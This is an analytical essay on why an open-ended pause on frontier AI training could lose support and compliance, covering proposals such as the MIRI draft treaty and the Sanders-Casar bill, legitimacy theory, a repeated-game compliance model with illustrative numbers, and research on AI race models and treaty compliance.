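# Why an AI Pause With No Agreed End May Lose Support and Compliance

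## What an open-ended AI halt is and how it could lose its hold

A frontier AI halt is a proposed stop to the training of the most capable general-purpose AI systems. "Frontier AI" refers to whichever systems are the most capable at a given time and to the training runs that produce them. Advocates fear that developers will soon build AI that people cannot control. Some want time to make development safe, and others want nobody to build the most powerful systems at all. Researchers, campaigners and members of the US Congress have proposed versions of a halt, but no government or group of companies has put one into force. A halt goes further than pacing, which would slow development without stopping it. Several AI company leaders have favoured pacing since September 2026.

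Proposals differ in how the halt would end. Some include an exit condition, a stated event, finding or date that relaxes or ends the halt. An open-ended halt has no end date and no other exit condition that the parties could agree had been met. This is attractive because nobody knows how long it will take to make advanced AI safe. But governments, companies and the public might tire of such a halt, or stop trusting it, while the danger remained. It could then end in a race to make up lost ground instead of an orderly resumption, in which the parties return to development together under agreed rules.

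### What would stop and what would keep running

Most halt proposals focus on training, the computation that produces an AI model, rather than on the computation that runs the finished model for users. One of the most detailed is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI. The paper uses "superintelligence" to mean AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

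Their draft treaty, which the United States and China would lead, centers on a compute limit, a cap on the computation anyone may use to train one AI system. Computation is measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Parties would prohibit training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>, and require neither for smaller ones. By the estimates that Scher and colleagues use, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup>, so the cap is low enough that nobody could lawfully repeat either run.

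A limit on computation would not be enough by itself, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computation. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research that advances AI towards superintelligence, a step they call "normally a bad idea" but necessary here. They would require any cluster larger than 16 H100s (Nvidia chips common in data centres, worth about $500,000 in total in 2025) to be kept in a monitored facility. People could still use existing AI models, and developers could still build narrow applications such as self-driving cars.

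Other proposals are narrower. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, organised the best-known call for a pause, an open letter of March 2023. In its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter* (2023), the institute said it was not asking to stop all AI research or the use of systems already on the market. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, likewise said the bill he wrote with Sen. Bernie Sanders in September 2026 would not pause all AI systems, and he spoke of the technology's potential for "medical breakthroughs".

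### How the main proposals would end

An exit condition needs a test and someone with the authority to judge whether it has been met. The proposals differ widely on both.

The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, has the simplest test for when a pause ends, which is how much time has passed. Signatories asked AI labs to pause "for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. But "at least" makes six months a minimum, and the signatories named nobody to decide whether the pause should continue after that. The institute's FAQ, published days later, dropped "at least" and described a pause "for 6 months". A lab that resumed training in the seventh month would have kept to the FAQ's wording, but critics could still have accused it of violating the letter's. The dispute never arose because the labs did not pause.

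Sanders and Casar's bill would "permanently prohibit" artificial superintelligence and "temporarily pause" work on the most advanced systems, in the words of the Associated Press reporter Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. The pause has a fairly clear exit. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it would last until a new federal regulator, the Department of Artificial Intelligence, is "up and running" and has established rules and a process for reviewing models. Outsiders could check whether both conditions had been met. But the regulator would control the timing, so an administration hostile to AI could keep the pause in place by never finishing the rules, and a friendly one could end it quickly with weak ones.

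The permanent ban would end only if Congress repealed it, and it may cover systems that already exist. The bill would also outlaw any system with one "precursor" trait, defined as a characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. One of the six listed traits is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critique in a libertarian magazine, compared that clause with the sponsors' press release, which described today's models as able to "automate research to build smarter AI". On that reading, the bill bans current frontier systems. A court might read the clause more narrowly, as covering only a system that can automate the whole research process. If courts adopted the broad reading, the pause could end on schedule and developers would still be unable to train anything better.

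Sanders had used a different kind of end clause in March 2026, in a bill with Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York to stop the construction of new AI data centres. According to the text quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*, the moratorium would hold until Congress passes a law that ensures "the safety and prosperity of the American people" and that "expressly terminates the moratorium". The clause clearly makes Congress the judge, but the test it sets is very vague. Congress could satisfy it whenever a majority chose to, and opponents of lifting the moratorium could always reply that safety and prosperity were not yet secure.

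Vague tests do more harm when no single body has the authority to decide whether they have been met. In October 2025 tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that its development will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". Pollsters could measure buy-in if someone set a threshold. Scientific consensus is harder to measure, because someone must first decide which scientists count and how many of them can dissent.

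Scher and colleagues intend their treaty to last "until the conditions surrounding AI development are no longer catastrophically dangerous". They suggest possible signs of this: a years-long record of solving problems in alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), an established consensus that the methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored project to develop AI with caution. World leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. The existence of a monitored project is easy to verify. The alignment record is harder to establish, because researchers would have to show that their methods work on systems more powerful than any they are allowed to build. Success on weaker models is some evidence, but the people most worried about superintelligence are the least likely to accept it.

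An Executive Council would govern the treaty, with the United States and China as its first members. If both governments must agree before the council lifts the restrictions, either could prolong the halt by saying it was unconvinced. This is the clearest case of an open-ended halt among the main proposals. The council would decide when the restrictions end, but its first two members are rivals, and the test gives them plenty of room to disagree, in good faith or bad.

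In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argued that some AI systems should not be built at all. He wrote that superhuman general-purpose AI would probably be uncontrollable, and proposed hard limits on the computation used to train and run AI, so that developers would concentrate on tools that people can understand and direct. Refusing to build such systems avoids disputes over whether a condition for ending a halt has been met, but people would have to accept the sacrifice with no promised end. Other writers, including Finke, have proposed ways to end a halt.

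### Legitimacy, and three ways to stop complying

A government or company may comply with a halt because it fears punishment, because compliance suits it, or because it thinks the rule deserves obedience. Legitimacy here means the belief among those bound by a rule that it is rightful and ought to be obeyed, even when breaking it would benefit them. A halt with plenty of legitimacy can survive some gaps in its inspections, which would have to catch nearly every violation if the halt lacked legitimacy.

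In a standard account of this kind of belief, "Managing Legitimacy" (1995), the sociologist Mark Suchman described it as a general perception that an organisation's actions are "desirable, proper, or appropriate" by the norms of some society. He distinguished between approving of an arrangement out of self-interest, approving of it on moral grounds, and simply taking it for granted. An AI halt would at first be too new for people to take for granted. If its members had joined mainly out of self-interest, their approval could change as soon as their interests did.

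In *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler reported interviews with Chicago residents about their dealings with police and courts. Those who saw the authorities as legitimate were more likely to report obeying the law, and this mattered more than how likely they thought they were to get caught. Fair procedures contributed much to that view, even among people who disliked the outcome. Tyler studied individuals and everyday laws, and relied on people's own accounts of their conduct, so the finding applies only loosely to governments deciding whether to build a secret data centre. It still suggests that who judges an exit condition, and by what procedure, could affect compliance. A party that argues for resuming development and loses may be more willing to keep complying if it had a fair hearing.

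The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane distinguish two senses of legitimacy in "The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions" (2006). An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, and in the sociological sense if people widely believe that it does. A halt could be fully justified by the danger and still lose its hold because the parties stopped believing in it. Erosion is the loss of this belief, but the standards that Buchanan and Keohane proposed for the right to rule still matter, since people often judge institutions by something like them. Under one of these standards, integrity, an institution loses its claim to rule if its conduct departs too far from its own stated goals and procedures. A halt that continued after its announced condition for ending had clearly been met would fail that standard, and one with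 no checkable condition could be accused of failing it at any time.

Parties that no longer respect a halt may comply less over time, defect or withdraw. Compliance decay is a gradual fall in how fully parties keep to the rule, through loopholes, weak enforcement or open breach. For example, when the United States adopted a national speed limit of 55 miles per hour in 1974, drivers slowed at first, but most of those on rural interstates came to exceed the limit while it was still law. Defection means breaking a halt, secretly or openly, while still bound by it. The Soviet Union defected from the Biological Weapons Convention by running a large secret weapons programme after joining it. Withdrawal means leaving by the legal route that the agreement provides, as the United States did when it left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 after giving six months' notice.

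A country can both cheat on a treaty and withdraw from it. International inspectors found North Korea in breach of its obligations under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993, and a decade later it announced its withdrawal. Scher and colleagues note that North Korea, a former member, went on to acquire nuclear weapons, and say that for superintelligence even one such case would be too many. By that standard, a legal withdrawal could be as dangerous as cheating, though it would at least give the other parties warning.

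### Four suspected causes of erosion

The drawbacks of a halt may seem to grow the longer it lasts. Scher and colleagues list several from the outset: the loss of beneficial AI, damage to industry and financial markets, new openings for authoritarian abuse, and leaks of sensitive information through inspections. They think the halt might need to last decades, and that five years might not be enough. Over that time, people would learn to name what they were missing, such as a medicine, but they wouldn't see the disaster the halt had prevented. The drawbacks won't necessarily seem to grow, however, since existing models would remain in use and businesses might adapt to them. New evidence of danger could also make the same drawbacks seem more acceptable.

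Parties may also suspect one another of using the halt to keep rivals behind the current leader. In September 2026 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States was ahead of China in AI "by a lot" and would keep it that way, Roll Call reported. A Chinese official who heard that speech and then received an American proposal for a halt would have reason to be suspicious, whatever the motive behind the proposal. Americans, in turn, could suspect China of using a halt to erase the US lead. Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would give up that lead, and they estimated in 2025 that a pause by the United States alone would last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They also expect each government to assume that the other is hiding chips. An exit condition that both sides could check would ease the fear of permanent disadvantage, because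 the leader could not keep finding reasons to extend the halt, but it would not help find hidden chips.

Public support for a halt could weaken, and elected governments could then become less willing to accept its drawbacks. Whether a halt is permanent may affect support as much as how strict it is. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, accepted that a temporary pause might be needed, perhaps for a number of years, but in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) he opposed the bill because it would impose a permanent and unilateral ban. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the bill's sponsors but declined to endorse the ban, asking for "a more measured approach". Both men take the risks of AI seriously and would be natural allies of a halt, so their reactions show that a ban with no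 end can lose likely supporters before it starts. These two cases can't show whether support fades over time, because that would require repeated measurements of the same public.

Finally, one defection may set off others. Some parties are little tempted to defect while the others comply, and would stop complying only if they thought that others had. AI company leaders have described their own position in roughly these terms. In early 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies had paused too, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did the same, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. Such conditional support makes a joint halt easier to start but also fragile, because a company that joins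 on the condition that others pause can leave if it believes they have resumed. Parties may leave even without proof of cheating. Scher and colleagues foresee leaders who must weigh the risk that a covert project builds superintelligence against the risk of abandoning the treaty and building it themselves.

These causes could reinforce one another. For example, a government that already finds the halt expensive has more reason to believe a rumour that its rival is cheating. But none of these causes is certain to occur. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, has argued that the greater danger is a moratorium that becomes permanent.

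### What evidence can contribute when no halt has existed

Nobody has seen a frontier AI halt succeed or fail, so any claim about how well one would last has to be inferred from other evidence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist, and Cappelletti reported that the Sanders and Casar bill faces "long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress.

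Strategic models treat governments or companies as players who choose between complying and defecting. They can show when keeping to a halt is in a player's interest, and how that changes with the gains from defecting or the chance of detection. Their conclusions are only as reliable as the payoffs the modeller assumes. Measurements of AI progress can supply some of those numbers, such as how quickly the computation needed for a given capability falls. But these measurements all come from a period of intense competition, and progress might slow a great deal if governments restricted both chips and research.

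Earlier moratoria provide evidence that models cannot, because they involved real governments, real money and decades of results. They covered warships, nuclear tests, whales, fish, oil and biological research, and in each case the parties could see what they had given up more clearly than parties to an AI halt could see a system that nobody had built. There are also few of these cases, and historians remember the dramatic ones. The cases can prove that a kind of failure is possible and show how it happened, but they can't be used to estimate how often an AI halt would fail.

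Opinion polls measure whether people support a halt now, usually as a hypothetical that doesn't mention the downsides. Studies of behaviour, such as how well people kept to rules during a long emergency, are more relevant to fatigue, but they cover individuals, not states. The conduct of AI companies and governments since 2023 is closest in subject because it involves the same actors and technology. But most of it consists of voluntary promises and public statements, and a company that drops a voluntary promise might still obey a law.

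Studies of treaty design compare many agreements to see whether features such as fixed terms or withdrawal clauses are associated with longer survival or better compliance. These studies are the most direct source on exit conditions, but governments choose the features themselves, which makes their effects hard to isolate. Negotiators who already distrust one another may insist on an easy way out, and if their treaty then collapses, the distrust may have contributed more than the clause.

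## When rivals keep to a halt: a strategic model

Game theorists study bargains such as an AI halt as repeated games, in which the same parties face the same choice repeatedly. Two rivals who meet only once may each do best by cheating. If they expect to meet again, a rival that cheats risks losing the other's future cooperation. An agreement can then hold without a court or police force, as long as each party would gain less by cheating today than it would lose later. Economists call this a self-enforcing agreement. Whether an AI halt could be self-enforcing depends on how the gain from cheating and the later loss change over time, and on how the parties expect the halt to end.

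### The compliance condition

Suppose two governments have agreed to a halt, and each decides once a year whether to comply or defect. A government that complies gets whatever a year of the halt is worth to it. A government that defects gets that plus a one-off gain, G(t), its temptation in year t. The rival then discovers the breach, and both race from the next year on. Game theorists call this response, in which one breach ends cooperation for good, a grim trigger.

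Five other quantities describe the future:

- d is the discount factor, or how much a payoff next year counts compared with the same payoff now.
- h is the chance each year that the parties reach the exit condition.
- V is the value of being in a halt that continues.
- S is the value of an orderly resumption.
- R is the value of racing.

A government complies in year t if

G(t) ≤ d[(1 − h)V + hS − R].

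The right-hand side is the halt's tolerance, the largest temptation to defect at which governments still comply. If a government complies this year, next year it will still be in the halt with probability 1 − h or at the exit with probability h. If it defects, it will be in a race. The tolerance is the expected value of next year's position after complying minus its value after defecting, discounted by one year. V equals the value of one year of compliance plus the discounted expected value of the following year's position, d[(1 − h)V + hS].

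### A worked example with invented numbers

Nobody has measured these quantities for AI, so the numbers are made up and only the pattern matters. Let d be 0.9, let each year of compliance be worth 1, and let racing be worth 0. Temptation starts at 3 and grows by 30% a year, so G(t) = 3 × 1.3<sup>t</sup>. Its values from year 0 to year 8 are 3.0, 3.9, 5.1, 6.6, 8.6, 11.1, 14.5, 18.8 and 24.5.

A halt with no exit would be worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 if it lasted forever, and its tolerance is 0.9 × 10 = 9. Temptation passes that level in year 5. If there is also a 20% chance each year of an orderly resumption worth 30, V rises to about 22.9 and the tolerance to 21.9, which temptation doesn't pass until year 8. But if the exit leads only to a race, so that S is 0, the same 20% chance lowers the tolerance to 2.6, and the halt fails immediately because temptation starts at 3.

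| Terms of the halt | Tolerance | Temptation first exceeds it | If both sides foresee this |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exit | 9.0 | Year 5 | Both defect at once |
| 20% yearly chance of orderly resumption | 21.9 | Year 8 | Holds in years 0 to 2, fails from year 3 |
| 20% yearly chance of an exit into a race | 2.6 | Year 0 | Both defect at once |
| No exit, temptation never above 8 | 9.0 | Never | Can hold indefinitely |

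In this example, an exit therefore raises the tolerance only if orderly resumption is worth more than 10, the value of a halt that goes on forever. A government that expects to be worse off after resumption than under the halt would prefer a halt with no exit.

The last column of the table comes from backward induction, which means working out what players will do at the end and reasoning back to the start. With no exit, both governments can see that they will defect in year 5, so complying in year 4 would not lead to any future cooperation. The tolerance in year 4 is zero and the temptation is 8.6, so both defect then too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier year back to year 0, so a halt that looked safe for five years fails on the first day.

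The chance of an orderly resumption partly prevents this unravelling, because the resumption might come before the collapse. In year 7, with collapse certain the year after, a side that complies still has a 20% chance of receiving 30, worth 5.4 after discounting. Temptation exceeds 5.4 from year 3 onwards, so the halt fails in year 3. In year 2 temptation is only 5.1, so both sides comply.

If both sides were certain of an orderly resumption worth 30 at the start of year 9, the halt would hold throughout, because even in its last year the temptation (24.5) would be below the tolerance (27). If the date were one year later, the temptation in the last year would be 31.8, and the halt would unravel from the start.

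Real governments wouldn't know the year in which temptation becomes too great, and they might not trust each other to reason this far ahead. Reinhard Selten and Rolf Stoecker found in 1986 that experienced players of laboratory games with a known last round usually cooperated until shortly before the end. As they gained more experience, though, they tended to plan their defection for earlier rounds. Cooperation probably unravels more slowly in practice than in theory, but it does tend to unravel.

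The surest remedy in the model is to limit the temptation to break the halt. If inspections and chip controls kept temptation permanently below the tolerance, the parties would have no last year to reason back from, and the halt could hold with or without an exit condition. The case for an exit condition therefore depends on temptation growing, and whether it grows depends on chips and algorithms.

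### Where the causes of erosion enter

Each suspected cause of erosion changes a different part of the condition. If the drawbacks of the halt seem larger, a year of compliance is worth less. In the version with no exit, halving that value cuts the tolerance from 9 to 4.5. If public support weakens, elected leaders may give less weight to benefits that arrive after they leave office, which lowers d. Reducing d from 0.9 to 0.8 cuts the tolerance to 4. If a government thinks there is a 10% chance each year that its rival will break the halt, the tolerance falls to 4.3. Any one of these changes moves the first failure from year 5 to year 2, even if no one reasons backwards.

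The fear that a halt will freeze rivals in place affects how governments judge the exit. A government that is behind may suspect the leader of planning to prolong the halt, and therefore think h is close to zero whatever the treaty provides. Or it may expect a resumption on the leader's terms, which lowers S. The two governments can calculate very different tolerances from the same exit clause, and the halt lasts only as long as the lower tolerance allows.

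Legitimacy reduces G(t), because a government that respects a rule loses something by breaking it, even if only its self-respect. Fear of AI mainly reduces R. If racing were worth −10 instead of 0, the tolerance with no exit would double to 18, and temptation wouldn't exceed it until year 7. Backward induction would still undo the halt, because both sides would foresee that. Fear would prevent this only if it also reduced the temptation, by persuading each government that it would be in danger even if it defected alone and won.

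### What published models of AI races found

Published models differ on whether such a temptation exists. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), written for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, models the United States and China. It begins with a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. Mutual cooperation brought the most economic growth, but the two countries ended up sabotaging each other. Repeated play, powerful new weapons and the option of striking first each made the rivalry worse. Conditions for cooperation appeared only when Root added shared risks that build up over time.

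Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to cooperate if the other does and to defect only if the other defects. If so, G(t) is negative, meaning that neither side wants to break a halt that the other is keeping. The danger then comes from mistaken beliefs about what the other side is doing.

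*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose either to race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or to pause. The team includes Aguirre and another member of the Future of Life Institute. If both states consider an uncontrolled superintelligence bad enough, both pause without needing any assurance. If they fear it less and are nearly level, both race. In between, either outcome is stable, and which one occurs depends on whether the states trust each other. The leader may also pause because it fears catastrophe, while the state behind races to overtake it. This is a problem for supporters of a halt, because it takes only one capable state with little fear of the technology. The model covers a single choice, so its results concern whether states would start a halt, not how long they would keep to one.

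Companies may race even when they would all be better off if nobody did. In the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), companies race to build artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human mental abilities) once the market exceeds a critical size, even though they expect to lose by achieving it. In some versions of the model, the outcome improved when companies could commit themselves in advance.

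R depends partly on how dangerous a race would be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of that danger. Each team has some skill and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team whose skill minus safety is highest builds the first AI, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus that team's safety level. Suppose skill ranges between 0 and 1, and each team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, two teams each choose a safety level of a half, which gives a 50% chance of disaster. With five teams, the chance is 80%. If there are two teams and each thinks a rival's success is only half as bad as a disaster, the chance of disaster falls to zero.

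Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can be harmful. When two teams know each other's skill, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader who sees a rival close behind cuts back on safety. Advocates of a halt usually want more transparency, and models of halts mostly support them. The results differ because parties in a single race can use the information only to compete, whereas in a repeated game they can also use it to reward restraint and respond to cheating.

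The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh studied that second use in two papers. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), two firms advance a technology until they stop, and stopping is permanent. More advanced technology brings more profit but also more risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. If each firm immediately sees the other stop, both stop by the point where the risk of going on outweighs the extra profit, even if the rival stands still. Backward induction leads the firms to stop in this model but destroys the halt in the worked example, because the last mover has different preferences. A firm past the point where the risk outweighs the extra profit wants to stop once its rival has stopped, while a government facing a large enough temptation wants to defect.

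This result depends on the firms being able to observe and trust each other. If each firm is slow to learn that the other has stopped, racing forever can become an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm would gain by changing course alone. If each firm thinks the other is too likely never to stop, racing until disaster is the only equilibrium. Faster detection can do harm when trust is moderate, because each firm is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself.

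Fudenberg and Koh's later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), allows firms to restart. In its model, safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, and disaster becomes possible only when capabilities run ahead of it. Firms that pace themselves advance as fast as safety knowledge allows and no faster. In one illustrative case, safety knowledge grows at half the top speed of AI development. Firms in that case can't sustain pacing if racing creates a disaster rate below 0.5 per unit of time. Between 0.5 and 1, pacing and racing are both stable, and above 1 only pacing is. In the middle range, a firm can't bring about pacing by slowing down on its own. In one example, a leader that slowed until its rival caught up and then raced earned slightly less than one that raced from the start.

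Progress on safety matters a great deal in this model because it lets firms expect some growth. In a version where the disaster rate is constant once firms run ahead of safety, pacing can be sustained only if the danger is at least 0.5 when safety knowledge grows at half of top speed, and at least 0.9 when it grows at a tenth. A halt during which nobody learned how to resume safely would hold only if the parties were much more afraid. Secrecy also makes restraint harder to sustain. At moderate levels of danger, pacing survives only if hidden progress is discovered within a certain time, because a firm that cheats undetected for longer builds a bigger lead before its rival responds.

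*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models something closer to a treaty between the United States and China. The two countries pause for 36 months, pay for monitoring, and may restart if they catch the other advancing in secret. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the later a country cheats, the less time it needs to catch up with the paused leader. At the start a secret programme would need 12 months to catch up. After 12 months of compliance it would need 8.6, and after 24 months 5.7. The less time a country has to respond, the more monitoring it needs, and eventually the monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth. With Gan's chosen payoffs, the agreement reaches that limit after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the limit to 31.8 months, and doubling it means no agreement can begin.

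The pattern is more informative than the dates, which aren't forecasts because Gan chose the payoffs for illustration and assumed that computing power doubles every six months. The agreement becomes harder to sustain even though the visible gap between the countries never changes. A follower with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months from the start, too quickly for any agreement to hold at the original monitoring cost. If both countries did the same safety research and verified it, the agreement could last 25.5 months.

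Gan also found that extreme danger can weaken a halt. If a race would bring an 80% chance of catastrophe, a country that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race, so its threat to restart isn't believable. Safety research makes the threat believable after about six months, but rising monitoring needs end the agreement after about ten months. Roussel and colleagues, by contrast, found that greater danger makes a pause more attractive. The effect of danger depends largely on whether the potential cheat shares the fear, since a country that does has little reason to cheat, while one that doesn't can take advantage of its rival's fear.

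Research on environmental treaties suggests a different limit. In "Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements" (1994), the economist Scott Barrett found that a treaty no member wants to leave can attract many countries when cooperation would achieve little, but only a few when it would achieve a lot. A frontier AI halt might avoid the worst of this problem because few countries can train frontier systems, but that advantage would shrink as more countries learned how.

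### Does the possibility of secret cheating make a halt impossible?

Some critics doubt that rivals would agree to a halt or keep to it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called the hope for an international safety treaty "fanciful" in 2024, according to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a forum post that disputes that a race is inevitable. Muhammad Amir, a doctoral researcher in international relations, argued in *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, that a freeze "fails the moment one suspects defection".

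The most detailed version of the argument is *Why I Think Pause is Impossible*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. According to the essay, repeated play can't protect a halt because the first party to reach superintelligence could take permanent control and end the game. Inspectors couldn't prevent this, since forbidden research may look like safety research until it succeeds. The essay then applies minimax regret, the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible regret is smallest. Under this rule, every government should defect, because pausing might leave it permanently subordinate to its rival, while defecting risks only a limited punishment.

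The first step is too strong. Cooperation in a repeated game doesn't require the game to go on forever, only a good enough chance of another round. A game with a 5% chance of ending each year is certain to end eventually, but players can still cooperate in it, though they will value the future less. The essay's author replies that superintelligence is different because a player chooses to end the game and profits by it. That is a fair point, but the prize then counts as part of the temptation. Even if the prize is very large, cooperation still depends on whether it exceeds the tolerance.

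Deterrence can work even when detection is uncertain. In Gan's example, each country gets 2.5 from cooperating, 3.2 from cheating successfully and 1 from a race. A 32% chance of catching a cheat in time is enough to make cheating a worse bet than cooperating. That threshold depends heavily on the payoff from successful cheating, and would be about 95% if the payoff were 30. Deterring a rational government also doesn't guarantee safety, because at the 32% level a government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three.

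Minimax regret ignores how likely each outcome is, and the essay's calculation omits the worst result of defecting. One commenter pointed out that a defector might build an AI that nobody controls and lose along with everyone else. The author accepted that this would make defecting a gamble, but replied that a halt would leave cheating to the most reckless parties, who worry least about this risk. That objection to a halt holds despite these flaws in the model, because a halt has to restrain the least frightened party able to break it.

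We can test Amir's claim against the worked example. With no exit and a temptation of 3, a government would tolerate considerable suspicion, complying as long as it put the yearly chance of a breach by its rival below about 17%. But the limit falls to 12% in year 1 and to 0.5% in year 4, when almost any rumour could end the halt. These figures assume that a breach leaves its victim no worse off than an ordinary race would. If the victim would be worse off, the limits are lower.

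The type of verification also matters. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares agreements that only monitor AI chips with agreements that build restrictions into them. Under monitoring alone, a country can defect suddenly, but its rival can respond just as quickly, which limits the gain from cheating. Built-in restrictions are harder to break, but a country that secretly learned to break them might gain a longer lead while its rival worked out how to free its own chips. Monitoring would fail if a decisive advance took only hours. A halt can therefore hold even though cheating is always possible, but it could become impossible to sustain if the prize grew very large or the time to respond very short.

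### Do governments break agreements on purpose?

All these models assume that a party breaks a halt because it expects to gain. In *On Compliance*, the international lawyers Chayes and Chayes (1993) thought this a poor guide to how treaties usually fail. They started from the assumption that states tend to comply. Governments help to write the treaties they join, so the terms already reflect their interests. Officials then follow the rules routinely, because reweighing the costs and benefits each time would take effort they need for other things. When states do fall short, they argued, the usual reasons are ambiguous wording, a lack of capacity to carry out the treaty, or social and economic changes that the government can't control. They preferred openness, technical help and better dispute settlement to punishment.

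They didn't claim to have proved that states tend to comply, and doubted that anyone could. Iraq, for example, invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and they saw no sensible way to calculate a rate of compliance from that record.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that compliance is generally high but saw a selection problem, since governments avoid signing treaties they expect to break. They compared these governments to school orchestras that rehearse less without making more mistakes because they have switched to easier music. A better test is a treaty's depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Many well-kept treaties were shallow. The SALT II arms treaty, for example, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to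 grow by 50 to 70%. Barrett thinks even the Montreal Protocol, which phased out ozone-damaging chemicals, may have led countries to do little that they wouldn't have done anyway.

Downs and colleagues used a repeated game much like the one above to show why an agreement's depth matters. Two countries start with tariffs of 100% and value next year's payoff at 95% of this year's. To sustain a 5% cut in tariffs, each must be ready to punish cheating for two periods. Even the threat of permanent punishment can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%, because the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from complying as the agreement gets deeper. Their main counterexample to Chayes and Chayes was the interwar naval treaty, which Japan broke deliberately and often in secret. They also noted that the World Trade Organization gained stronger powers of retaliation when its members agreed to open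 their markets further.

Some deep treaties seem to have worked with little enforcement. The START treaty cut US and Soviet nuclear warheads by about 40%. Downs and colleagues acknowledged such cases, but suggested that START looks deeper than it was because the Soviet system that had built the weapons was collapsing.

An AI halt would be a very deep agreement, because it would stop companies and governments from doing something they are now doing as fast as they can. The high compliance that Chayes and Chayes observed elsewhere is therefore weak evidence that parties would keep to a halt. Their argument from routine, that governments stick with a decision unless circumstances have clearly changed, is also less persuasive here because circumstances in AI change every few months. Downs and colleagues have the better case on the central question of why a party would leave an AI halt.

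Chayes and Chayes better explain how a halt might collapse before anyone means to break it. A government could fail to find every chip on its territory, or disagree in good faith about whether a piece of research is forbidden. A rival following a grim trigger would respond by racing, ending the halt over a mistake. Chayes and Chayes recommended judging a treaty by whether overall compliance is "acceptable" for its purpose, which leaves room to forgive small lapses. Scher and colleagues would leave almost no such room for superintelligence. Parties could still treat a late report or a disputed experiment differently from a secret training run, if they had agreed beforehand how to classify each.

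## Why an AI halt may grow costlier and easier to break

The worked example of two governments keeping to a halt used an invented figure of 30% a year for the growth in the temptation to defect. In a real halt, the temptation would depend on how much a defector could achieve with its chips, how many others had enough chips to try, and how much people thought they were missing. Researchers have measured parts of this, but only while companies were racing to develop AI.

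### Why a fixed compute limit doesn't freeze AI

A compute limit restricts how much computation developers use but not how efficiently they use it. Better algorithms and cleaner training data both raise that efficiency. If efficiency triples in a year, a training run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP achieves what required 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP the year before. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) therefore expects AI to keep improving under a compute limit, even one set below the amount developers commonly use.

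Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit capabilities directly, but they limit training compute because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. They set their ban at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, below the level where they expected models trained with 2025 algorithms to be dangerous, to leave a buffer for better algorithms. Monitoring starts at 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP because hobbyists wouldn't cross that threshold by accident and models of that size had so far seemed innocuous. A third limit, 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, covers further training of models that existed before the treaty. By mid-2025 there were 50 to 100 models above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, many of them free to download. Governments couldn't stop people from running those models, but might stop them from making large changes.

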